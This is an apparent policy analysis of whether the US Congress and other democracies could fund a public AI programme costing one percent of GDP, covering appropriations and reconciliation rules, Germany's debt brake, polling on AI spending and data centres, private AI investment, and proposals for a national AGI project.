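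Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's $350 billion request for one-time mandatory money into the regular defence bill, mostly for weapons that the armed forces already use. The largest item was $40.6 billion for multi-year contracts to produce nine types of missile. Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, got $9.4 billion of the $17.1 billion that the Pentagon had sought for it through reconciliation, and the F-35 fighter got $5.7 billion. Autonomous warfare accounted for about 15 percent of the request but only about 4 percent of the money that the committee moved.

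The *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the committee's reasons. Manufacturers won't build new production lines unless they expect orders to continue, and one year's money doesn't assure them of that. The administration had wanted to begin multi-year missile contracts with one-time money, which the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms". A stopgap law doesn't renew reconciliation money, so programmes that rely on it can run out of money when Congress passes its spending bills late. The Pentagon had also committed only half of the defence money from the 2025 reconciliation law in almost a year.

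The senators had a stake in this argument, since appropriators control annual funding but not reconciliation. But House Republicans had raised similar doubts. In April Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, advised Air Force officials to put their priorities in the base budget or a supplemental request, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The committee kept its total almost exactly to the president's request for the regular bill, so it had to find room for the $69 billion. It did this partly by funding several warships in instalments, which postpones some of their cost. A $320 billion AI programme would take up 30 percent of the same bill, far more than the committee could make room for by postponing payments for ships.

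An AI project would need both kinds of money. Its managers would want the freedom to change plans as the technology changed, which was Hurst's argument for reconciliation. But companies would hesitate to build power stations and chip factories for a customer whose funding might end after a year.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lame-Duck Congress Faces a Shutdown Deadline*). *Fortune* said the $1.5 trillion defence request had no chance of passing (Rogelberg, 2026, *Pete Hegseth’s $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget request is DOA*). The Senate's defence bill was still a committee draft in mid-November, and neither chamber had finished its 12 appropriations bills by the end of the month.

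The stopgap law that Congress passed in the summer expires on December 11. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another one lasting until "sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had asked for exceptions in it, including more money for defence and Golden Dome.

Congress still had no deal by December 7. The Senate was preparing a large package that combined a stopgap with the defence policy bill, a farm bill and other measures, while House Republican leaders preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). President Trump was still calling for a $1.5 trillion defence budget, but officials were considering a smaller increase to replace munitions. Hurst put that need at $45 billion (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*),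 or about 0.13 percent of GDP.

From January, Republicans won't be able to pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes. Democrats could pass one alone, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Reconciliation helps most when one party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency, which can't happen again before January 2029 unless control of Congress changes between elections. Until then, a one percent AI programme would need support from both parties, with or without reconciliation. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has named health care, tariffs and ending the Iran war as his party's priorities.

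### Emergency money

Congress can also label spending as an emergency, which exempts it from the limits on total appropriations. Since 1991 the White House budget office has tested whether such spending is necessary, sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. Congress can apply these tests loosely. In 1999 it labelled $4.5 billion for the 2000 census as emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

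Congress could therefore label AI spending as an emergency if enough members wanted to. That would spare the other subcommittees from making cuts, and emergency bills can be far larger than one percent of GDP, as pandemic relief was. But an emergency appropriation still needs 60 votes to pass the Senate.

In June 2026 the White House asked for $87.6 billion in extra funding, mostly for the Iran war. The Pentagon's part included almost $12 billion for drones, satellite networks, advanced computing and other priorities, some of which seemed to have little to do with the war. An AI programme could also get some of its money through a bill about something else. But Democrats opposed the request because the war was unpopular and the Pentagon still had unspent money from 2025, and Republicans looked for another way to pass the funding.

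A president who declares a national emergency can redirect some money, but only money that Congress has already provided. In 2019 Trump used such a declaration to take $3.6 billion from military construction projects for a wall on the Mexican border. That is about a ninetieth of what a one percent AI programme would cost.

### Three ways to pay

The table compares $320 billion with the main federal totals. The figures for interest and discretionary spending are rounded from CBO's projections.

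| Federal total | Amount | $320 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit, fiscal 2026 | $1.85 trillion | 17% |
| Interest on the debt, fiscal 2026 | About $1 trillion | 32% |
| All discretionary spending, fiscal 2026 | About $1.9 trillion | 17% |
| Discretionary spending outside defence, fiscal 2026 | About $1 trillion | 32% |
| Senate defence bill, fiscal 2027 | $1.07 trillion | 30% |

Borrowing is the easiest choice politically, because no one's taxes go up and no one's programme gets cut. It would raise the 2026 deficit from about 5.8 to 6.8 percent of GDP. At an interest rate of 4 percent, borrowing for a single year of the programme would add about $13 billion to annual interest payments, more than the federal government now spends each year on all AI programmes other than weapons.

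If Congress borrowed one percent of GDP every year from 2027 to 2036 to fund the programme, and also borrowed to pay the interest, it would add about 10 percent of GDP to the federal debt by the end, on top of the roughly 120 percent that CBO already expected. Congress would also have to vote sooner on raising the legal limit on federal debt, since each year of the programme would add as much debt as the government now adds in two ordinary months.

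Taxes would have to rise by about $2,400 a year per household. Congress could collect that by increasing everyone's income tax bill by about 12 percent. If it taxed only companies, the corporate tax rate would have to go from 21 percent to about 38 percent, even if companies didn't respond by moving profits abroad or investing less. Congress could also introduce a national sales tax. CBO estimated in 2024 that a 5 percent value-added tax on most goods and services would raise about $3.4 trillion over ten years, or close to one percent of GDP.

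To pay for the programme through cuts, Congress would have to eliminate nearly a third of non-defence discretionary spending, which covers areas such as scientific research, housing aid, national parks and air traffic control. For 2027 the White House proposed cutting health research, heating assistance and many other domestic programmes by about 10 percent overall (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An AI programme would need cuts three times as deep. Congress could instead take the money from Social Security by reducing each pension by nearly a fifth, but the Byrd rule forbids doing this through reconciliation.

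A real package would probably combine all three. The New Deal jobs programmes, the 2009 stimulus and pandemic relief relied mainly on borrowing, and an AI programme of this size probably would too. Lenders would matter more than they did then, because interest already costs the government about as much as defence.

### Governments that control their legislatures

Most other democracies have fewer stages at which a budget can fail. In Britain only the government can propose new spending, it normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay for at most a month a bill that deals only with money. A prime minister who wanted to spend £30 billion on AI could announce it in a budget and expect to win the vote.

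Under South Korea's constitution, the National Assembly can cut spending items but needs the government's consent to increase them or add new ones. In Japan, the lower house's decision on the budget prevails if the upper house rejects it or fails to act within 30 days.

These governments still answer to lenders and to their own members. In September 2022 the British government under Liz Truss announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Interest rates on government debt jumped, the Bank of England had to step in to steady the market, and Truss announced her resignation within a month. Investors might object less to borrowing for data centres than for tax cuts if they thought AI would raise growth, but a government couldn't be sure of that in advance.

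A prime minister without a majority has less control. French governments can pass a budget without a vote unless parliament removes them, and in December 2024 parliament removed Michel Barnier when he tried to pass part of his budget this way.

Countries in the European Union also have to follow its limits on spending growth and debt. In 2025 the EU agreed to let members exceed those limits by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year, for up to four years, to pay for defence. A government could fit a one percent military AI programme inside that allowance if it hadn't already used it for other defence spending, but the allowance doesn't cover civilian AI.

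### Germany's debt brake

Germany has one of the strictest fiscal rules of any large democracy. The debt brake, which parliament added to the constitution in 2009, limits the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 percent of GDP, or about €16 billion a year. An AI programme of one percent of GDP would cost about €45 billion, so taxes or spending cuts would have to fund most of it even if the government borrowed for nothing else.

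In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the constitution so that the debt brake no longer applies to defence and certain other security spending above one percent of GDP. The exemption has no upper limit. Besides defence, it covers civil protection, the intelligence services, the protection of information technology systems, and aid to countries under illegal attack. The conservatives and Social Democrats, who were negotiating a new coalition, needed votes from the Greens to reach the required two-thirds majority, and the Greens had pressed for this wider list.

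Some AI spending clearly qualifies for the exemption. An autonomous drone is defence spending, and a model that helps the foreign intelligence service translate intercepted messages belongs to the intelligence budget. Cyber spending is explicitly covered, so the government could borrow for AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in public computer networks. Because Germany already spends well over one percent of GDP on defence, all additional spending in these categories is exempt. The Bundestag could approve €45 billion of borrowing for military AI with the same ordinary majority as any budget.

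A general-purpose model for industry and universities is harder to fit under the defence exemption. The government could argue that such a model would also help the army or protect computer networks, but opponents could challenge that in the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2023 the court stopped an earlier government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. It ruled, among other things, that emergency borrowing must have a clear connection to the emergency that justified it. The case didn't concern the defence exemption, which didn't exist yet, but a finance minister who relabelled AI spending as defence would risk a similar ruling.

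The 2025 amendment also created a 12-year, €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection, outside the debt brake. Its governing law lists research and digital technology among its purposes, so public data centres could qualify. The fund comes to about €42 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of GDP. Even if Germany spent all of it on AI and nothing on railways, hospitals or power lines, the fund alone would fall just short of one percent.

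## Would voters support it?

Most American voters would probably oppose spending one percent of GDP on AI if they knew what it cost. Majorities want the United States to lead in AI, but majorities also think the technology is developing too fast, and fewer people support public funding when a pollster names a sum. No published poll in the United States or any other democracy appears to cover AI spending near one percent of GDP. The nearest, from June 2024, was about spending $32 billion, a tenth of one percent of 2026 GDP. Sixty percent of likely voters opposed the spending.

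### Do voters want to lead in AI?

In spring 2025, RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, asked 2,000 American adults how important it was for the US to be the world leader in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 72 percent answered 6 or higher (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025).

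A year later the support looked much weaker. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults conducted June 22 to 28, 2026. Only 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent thought it somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important.

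Most of the gap probably comes from the different cutoffs the two organisations used. Someone who gave RAND a 6, one step above the midpoint, counts towards the 72 percent. A person with the same mild view would probably have told Pew "somewhat important", which doesn't count towards the 43 percent. Including Pew's "somewhat" answers raises its total to 77 percent. Counting only RAND's 9s and 10s lowers its total to about 45 percent, close to Pew's original 43 percent.

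Opinion may also have cooled. RAND ran its survey a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and share prices fell sharply. Since then, Americans have become more worried about AI. In March 2026, 55 percent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). But worry about China has hardly changed. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) found that 75 percent were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States, down from 78 percent a year earlier. Nobody has published results for the same leadership question in both years, so the effect of timing is uncertain, but wording alone could account for nearly all the gap.

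The 43 percent is the more useful figure for judging whether voters would support a very expensive programme. People who think leadership is "somewhat important" might support a research grant, but they are unlikely to accept higher taxes or cuts to other programmes to pay for leadership.

Americans also consider leadership in AI less important than other aims. In September 2026, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with countries such as China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

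### Do they want AI to move faster?

People can want their country to be ahead and still want AI companies to slow down. In the same September survey, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

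Other pollsters have found nearly the same thing all year. In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). YouGov (2026) found the same percentages in a survey of 1,559 adult citizens from July 25 to 27. In an early May survey, 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, according to another YouGov poll summary (2026).

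Some pollsters ask about the trade-off between safety and speed, because a question about pace alone doesn't show what people would give up for safety. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86 percent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for what companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

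When Gallup asked Americans to choose in 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most respondents must have wanted both safety rules and an American lead (Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

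Some voters are more evenly divided when the question mentions China. In a May 2026 survey, Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, at 42 percent each, between making AI safe and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China. Among other Trump voters, 54 percent chose safety even if China would then move faster (*Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, 2026).

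Even people who want America to stay ahead of China may prefer a cheaper way of doing it. In January 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours regulation, asked 1,228 people how America should keep its lead. Export controls and security requirements to slow China down were preferred by 45 percent, and subsidies and lighter regulation to speed America up by 25 percent (AIPI, 2025). The second option combined two policies, so some people may have rejected it because of the lighter regulation rather than the subsidies.

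A national project to speed up AI progress would go against these preferences. Its supporters could instead present it as a way to bring a dangerous technology under public control, and distrust of the industry might help them. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But voters don't have much faith in politicians either. In the September survey, 39 percent thought neither party could do a good job of handling AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats and 21 percent trusted the Republicans.

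### Will they pay for it?

Public support for AI spending is highest in polls that leave out the price. Issues & Insights' *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) reports a survey of 1,478 adults taken from January 29 to 31, 2025, just after the DeepSeek shock. Respondents were asked whether the government should invest more in AI "to stay competitive with China". Fifty-four percent said yes, though about half of them wanted only moderately more. Thirty percent said no.

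Two polls from June 2024 are more revealing because both were about the same plan. In May, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had proposed raising federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. They wanted to use emergency appropriations to get there quickly (Ambrose, 2024, *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*).

AIPI asked nearly 1,500 voters about the plan's main ideas without giving the sum. Forty-five percent supported federal funding for AI research to "keep the U.S. ahead on AI", 19 percent opposed it and about a third were unsure (Robertson (2024), in *Voters like the Senate’s AI ‘road map,’ with an asterisk*). A few weeks later, Data for Progress (2024), a progressive polling firm, asked 1,225 likely voters about spending "nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money" on AI research and development. Thirty-four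 percent supported it and 60 percent opposed it.

Besides the difference in price, the second question mentioned taxpayers and left out the goal of keeping the country ahead. Data for Progress ran its poll with Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against large technology companies and used the results to argue for consumer protection laws (Accountable Tech's *Public Support for AI Consumer Protections* (2024)). Only 5 percent of the poll's respondents answered "don't know", so many people who would have been unsure in AIPI's poll may have had to pick a side. Still, support fell by 11 points and opposition tripled, which suggests that undecided voters mostly turn against AI funding once they hear a large number.

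The Data for Progress question also omitted that the $32 billion was per year, and including this detail might have increased opposition further. Congress never came close to providing that much.

The poll closest in size to the one percent threshold was about defence. In July 2026, YouGov asked about raising the Defense Department's budget from $891 billion in 2026 to $1.14 trillion in 2027, an increase of about $250 billion, or 0.7 percent of the GDP projected for 2027. Thirty percent supported the increase and 55 percent opposed it. Opposition to the Iran war probably explains part of that result, since 60 percent thought the country was spending too much on the war. Still, most respondents opposed an increase smaller than the threshold, in an area with far more established support than AI.

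| Poll | Question | Increase or sum as a share of GDP | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson, June 2024 | Federal funding for AI research to keep the US ahead | No price | 45% | 19% |
| Data for Progress, June 2024 | Nearly $32 billion for AI research and development | 0.1% | 34% | 60% |
| Issues & Insights, January 2025 | More government investment in AI to compete with China | No price | 54% | 30% |
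| YouGov, July 2026 | Defence budget up from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion | 0.7% | 30% | 55% |

AI would also have to compete with programmes that voters like much more. In a survey from February 6 to 9, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked about ten areas of federal spending, which did not include AI. Sixty-nine percent wanted to spend more on Social Security and 67 percent on Medicare, the health programme for older people, compared with 34 percent for defence and 34 percent for colleges and universities. In a January 2026 survey reported in Research!America's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026), nearly seven in ten adults said Congress should invest more taxpayer money in science and technology. But Research!America lobbies for research funding, and the question did not mention cost. In the same survey, 49 percent saw AI more as a risk than as an improvement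 to their lives.

Voters don't like most ways of raising the money. In YouGov's February poll, 43 percent wanted lower federal spending overall and 28 percent wanted more. Half wanted the government to collect less in tax and 19 percent wanted it to collect more. Corporate income tax was the exception, as 49 percent wanted to raise it and 18 percent wanted to cut it. Congress could therefore try to fund an AI programme by raising this tax, but it would have to nearly double the rate.

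The clearest evidence of how quickly support falls as costs rise comes from data centres, which would take up much of an AI programme's budget. In January 2026, Public First asked 2,093 adults for POLITICO whether they would accept a new data centre in their area. Support halved if it added $10 a month to their energy bills. At $25 a month, 48 percent of those who had been willing to support the project would oppose it (Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*). Funding a programme of one percent of GDP through taxes would cost the average household about $200 a month.

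Those respondents were considering a building near their homes, and a federal programme could put its data centres elsewhere. But Americans have also turned against data centres in general. Half of the adults in the January survey supported building more of them in the United States. By October about two-thirds opposed new ones, and 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The two polls used different questions, so they give only a rough measure of the change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* compares the Center's own surveys and reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, to 61 percent.

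People are more willing to accept data centres when they come with regulation. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a choice in June between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no new AI rules. The ban won by 57 to 21 percent. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules and help for workers, 47 percent chose to allow them and 38 percent chose the ban. Similarly, in a 2024 Data for Progress survey, 73 percent agreed that Congress should not fund AI research until it had passed safety laws, though they might not have supported the funding afterwards.

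There is even less evidence from other democracies. Public First asked voters in 15 large countries about building more AI data centres. About 30 percent in Britain, Germany and France were in favour, compared with 26 percent in the United States and 65 percent in India, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The question was about construction in general, not public money. South Korea has the largest AI budget relative to its economy, but its government raised it without a public vote, so the increase shows what legislators accepted and not necessarily what voters wanted.

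### Why support for a goal overstates support for its cost

When pollsters ask only whether the country should lead in AI, people don't have to think about what they would give up. They can support AI leadership, larger pensions and lower taxes in the same survey. Congress has to choose among them or borrow, and opponents of the spending will tell voters about that choice.

Many people also have no firm opinion about AI policy, so they rely on whatever the question mentions. "Keep the U.S. ahead" makes them think of the benefit, and "taxpayer money" makes them think of the cost. In the January survey on data centres, about a quarter of respondents didn't know what a data centre was or gave a wrong answer about its main purpose. Opinions formed while answering a survey can change quickly when a real proposal appears.

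Questions about whether to spend "more" have a further weakness. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien explained it in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), which compares voters to a device that switches the heating off when a room is warm enough. In his model, a person's answer depends on the gap between the level of spending they want, P*, and the current level, P:

R = P* − P

If R is above zero, the person wants more spending. If Congress then raises the budget, P rises and R falls, unless the person has also come to want a higher level.

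Suppose a voter wants the government to spend $30 billion a year on AI. While it spends about $10 billion, she tells pollsters it should spend more. Once the budget passes $30 billion, she wants it to spend less, although Congress would still have to add $290 billion to reach one percent of GDP. Many of the 54 percent who wanted more AI investment in January 2025 could have been like her, and the poll doesn't show how many wanted a Manhattan Project.

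Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social programmes. In 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, more than half of Americans in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic study, thought the country spent too little on defence. By 1985, after several years of large increases in defence spending, fewer than a fifth did. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found similar reactions in Britain and Canada, though mainly on issues people follow closely.

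Most people don't know what the government spends on AI, so they might not react to the first increases. An AI budget could perhaps grow from $10 billion to $30 billion without much effect on opinion. But by the time it approached $320 billion, it would have been in the news for years. The model allows for lasting support if something raises the level of spending that people want, as the Soviet invasion did for defence.

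### How party and age divide voters

Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI and worry less about how fast it is advancing. How the two parties divide over funding it depends on who proposes the spending.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leadership is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% | 26% (18 to 29) | 56% (65 and over) |
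| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | n/a | n/a |
| The government should invest more in AI (Issues & Insights, January 2025) | 53% | 61% | n/a | n/a |
| Support for $32 billion of AI research (Data for Progress, June 2024) | 38% | 30% | 41% (under 45) | 31% (45 and over) |
| Support for a larger defence budget (YouGov, July 2026) | 11% | 65% | n/a | n/a |

In 2024, when Schumer was promoting the $32 billion plan and a Democrat was president, Democrats were more willing than Republicans to pay. In January 2025, days after Trump took office, Republicans were more willing. The questions were different, but POLITICO's data centre survey provides more direct evidence that voters respond to who is sponsoring a plan. Forty-nine percent of Kamala Harris voters supported building more data centres, but only 28 percent did when the question described the construction as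 a push by Trump to develop AI. Among undecided voters, support fell from 36 to 15 percent. Part of that fall may reflect the mention of AI, which the first version of the question left out.

Such a divide would make it hard for either party to build the broad support that an AI programme needs under the Senate's 60-vote rule. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their voters are the most worried about the pace of AI, though they may be more open to paying for safety. In AIPI's 2024 poll, nearly three-quarters of Democrats supported federal funding for safety tests of advanced AI, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. But testing models costs far less than building them and would take up only a small part of a $320 billion budget.

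Older Americans are more than twice as likely as the youngest adults to care strongly about the United States leading in AI. But in 2024, likely voters aged 45 and over opposed the $32 billion by 64 to 31 percent, while those under 45 opposed it by a narrower 53 to 41. Although the two surveys are two years apart, they suggest that the people who care most about American leadership in AI are not the most willing to pay for it. Older people also vote at higher rates and receive most of the pensions and health benefits that an AI programme would compete with for funding.

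### How far does opinion bind legislators?

Congress can fund a programme without steady majority support from the public, as it did with Apollo. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied 357 large changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed as well, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and the link was strongest on prominent issues.

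Legislators have more freedom on issues that get little public attention. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with law on 39 policies in the American states and found that the law matched majority opinion only about half the time. The match was better on issues that received more public attention. Most federal science spending receives little attention, and Congress can raise a laboratory's budget by a few billion dollars without many voters learning of it.

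Even when voters pay little attention to an issue, legislators consider what voters might come to think. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress ask themselves whether a future opponent could use a vote against them. An opponent can do this most easily when voters can feel a policy's effect, connect it to something the government did and find out how their representative voted. A member could safely vote for an unpopular research grant that nobody will mention, but might avoid an equally unpopular measure that would make a good campaign advertisement.

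The 2027 defence budget shows that legislators will sometimes go against majority opinion even on very large sums. The defence committees in both chambers were willing to add about $242 billion to the Pentagon's regular budget, almost exactly the increase that 55 percent of the public opposed in July. But 65 percent of Republicans supported that increase, and Republicans controlled the committees, so most Republican members were voting with their own party's supporters. No poll has found comparable support in either party for AI spending of a stated amount. The defence increase was not yet law in early December.

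An AI programme might attract little attention at first. In January 2026, data centres ranked low among the issues that adults considered most important, while half named the cost of living. A government could put some of the spending in the defence budget, fund the programme by borrowing and increase it a little each year. Germany's renewable energy surcharge grew gradually to about three-quarters of one percent of GDP, although customers eventually noticed it on their bills.

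In the United States, AI is already attracting political attention, before the government has spent much on it. In a May survey, nearly eight in ten registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In AIPI's June survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue. Political groups for and against regulation spent millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, and local opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data centre projects, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). A federal programme's data centres would need sites, power lines and often water, so many communities would learn about the programme from a planning dispute.

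Most voters would probably not notice a programme costing a few tens of billions of dollars a year, especially if several agencies shared the money. They would notice one costing $320 billion, because Congress would have to make room for it in the yearly spending bills. Committee chairs who lost funding to it would have good reason to publicise the cost. The programme would cost an average of about $735 million a year for each of the 435 House districts, and a challenger could easily ask what else the district might have done with the money.

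## Why would a legislature pay for what private companies already fund?

Companies will invest about $581 billion in AI in the United States in 2026, or 1.8 percent of GDP, without any vote in Congress. People who still want a national AI project mostly want it for security or public control, and Congress can get much of both through regulation, contracts and loan guarantees at a small fraction of that cost. The cost to the government would be near one percent of GDP mainly if investors stopped funding AI, if the government took over the work and kept companies from selling the results, or if it offered a generous tax credit whose cost grew with private investment.

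### What companies spend

The $581 billion estimate comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). It counts capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, and leaves out running costs such as wages and electricity. The bank's economists started with the $794 billion that analysts expected the largest American cloud and internet companies to invest worldwide. They subtracted what those companies had invested in 2022, because the bank's analysts believe nearly all the growth since then has gone into AI. Then they added investment by other listed companies and some important private ones, and removed projects outside the United States.

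Goldman acknowledges that some of its assumptions are hard to verify and that it may count some equipment twice. But it checked its result against two other estimates, one based on the profits of companies involved in the build-out and one on official data, and both came to just under $600 billion.

Official statistics can't show exactly how much companies spend on AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, explains that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Data on computer purchases include ordinary office machines, and company accounts can miss data centres that a firm leases instead of building. Researchers therefore usually estimate how much companies would have spent without the AI boom and count anything above that as AI spending.

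Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, used this method for Epoch AI and put AI investment at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, found that spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter, up from an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is a fairer measure of AI spending than the full 2.5 percent. Juniewicz's figure is lower partly because it counts fewer kinds of equipment and partly because spending has risen quickly since the first quarter. Private AI investment is therefore very likely above one percent of GDP, though perhaps well below Goldman's 1.8 percent.

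Individual companies now spend sums that would be large for a government. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, about $200 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and about $140 billion at Meta. These are worldwide totals and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Together the four companies expect to invest more than $720 billion, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

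Goldman expects AI investment in the United States to reach 2.5 percent of GDP in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. For comparison, American railway investment peaked at 2.6 percent of GDP in 1854, according to *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by White House economists.

Federal spending on AI other than weapons is at most about $10 billion a year, and companies invest more than fifty times as much. A public programme of $320 billion would increase the national total by a little over half if companies kept investing at the same rate, which they might not. Klein reports that chips and memory are already in short supply, so the programme would raise prices and buy some hardware that companies would otherwise have bought. The country would gain less computing power than $320 billion would normally buy, at least until manufacturers built more factories.

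This objection is weaker in Europe. Private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the United States but about $50 billion in the European Union, according to the same White House chapter. A European parliament can't assume that local companies will build the most advanced systems without public help. It could still buy access to American systems, which would cost much less than funding European ones.

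### The case for a national project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project in the first of 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The project would race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every kind of mental work. The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to put the project's orders ahead of other customers'.

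The commission did not name a sum or explain why private investment would be too small. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". Axios (2025) found a broad desire in both parties in Washington to outcompete China, and the proposal suited that aim, but Congress has not funded the programme.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly, until they gave whoever controlled them a decisive military advantage. He argued that private laboratories could not protect such systems from Chinese spies, and that no company's chief executive should command what would amount to a superweapon. He therefore predicted that the US government would start its own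 project by 2027 or 2028. Companies might still do much of the work, as contractors do for the Pentagon.

Aschenbrenner also forecast that worldwide AI investment could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027. Goldman estimates that it reached that level in 2026. His forecast has held up well, but investors have paid so far. That removes one reason for Congress to pay, though his argument about security doesn't depend on who does.

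*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and data centre builders. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that American data centres relied on Chinese components that could hide tools for spying or sabotage. If so, faster American research could help China as much as the United States, so their plan would secure the laboratories before speeding up research.

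Harris and Harris expected Congress to pay for only part of the project. The largest technology companies were then expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and a secure national project would cost significantly more. Harris and Harris proposed that private investors keep funding the computing power and receive profits from any models the project could safely sell. Tax breaks could encourage investors to stay. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping AI under control, because companies have too little reason to fund those well. It would use money that doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, so that late budgets wouldn't interrupt the work.

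Under that arrangement, federal spending could stay far below one percent of GDP. If the government paid for security, oversight and control research that cost a tenth as much as this year's private investment, for example, it would spend $58 billion, or less than 0.2 percent of GDP. Harris and Harris thought Congress might provide a record sum only after "warning shots", demonstrations of AI that looked unmistakably like a weapon of mass destruction. They warned that by then it would probably be too late to start a project with reasonable security.

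The plan's weak point is that investors will pay only while they expect to have something to sell. If the government decided that the best models were too dangerous to sell, the project would lose the revenue meant to fund it, and Congress would have to fund the work itself or let it shrink. Replacing the investors entirely would cost 1.8 percent of GDP a year at the 2026 level of private investment. This is the most direct way the security argument could lead to spending above one percent, but it requires the government to ban sales in an industry that the stock market and many businesses depend on.

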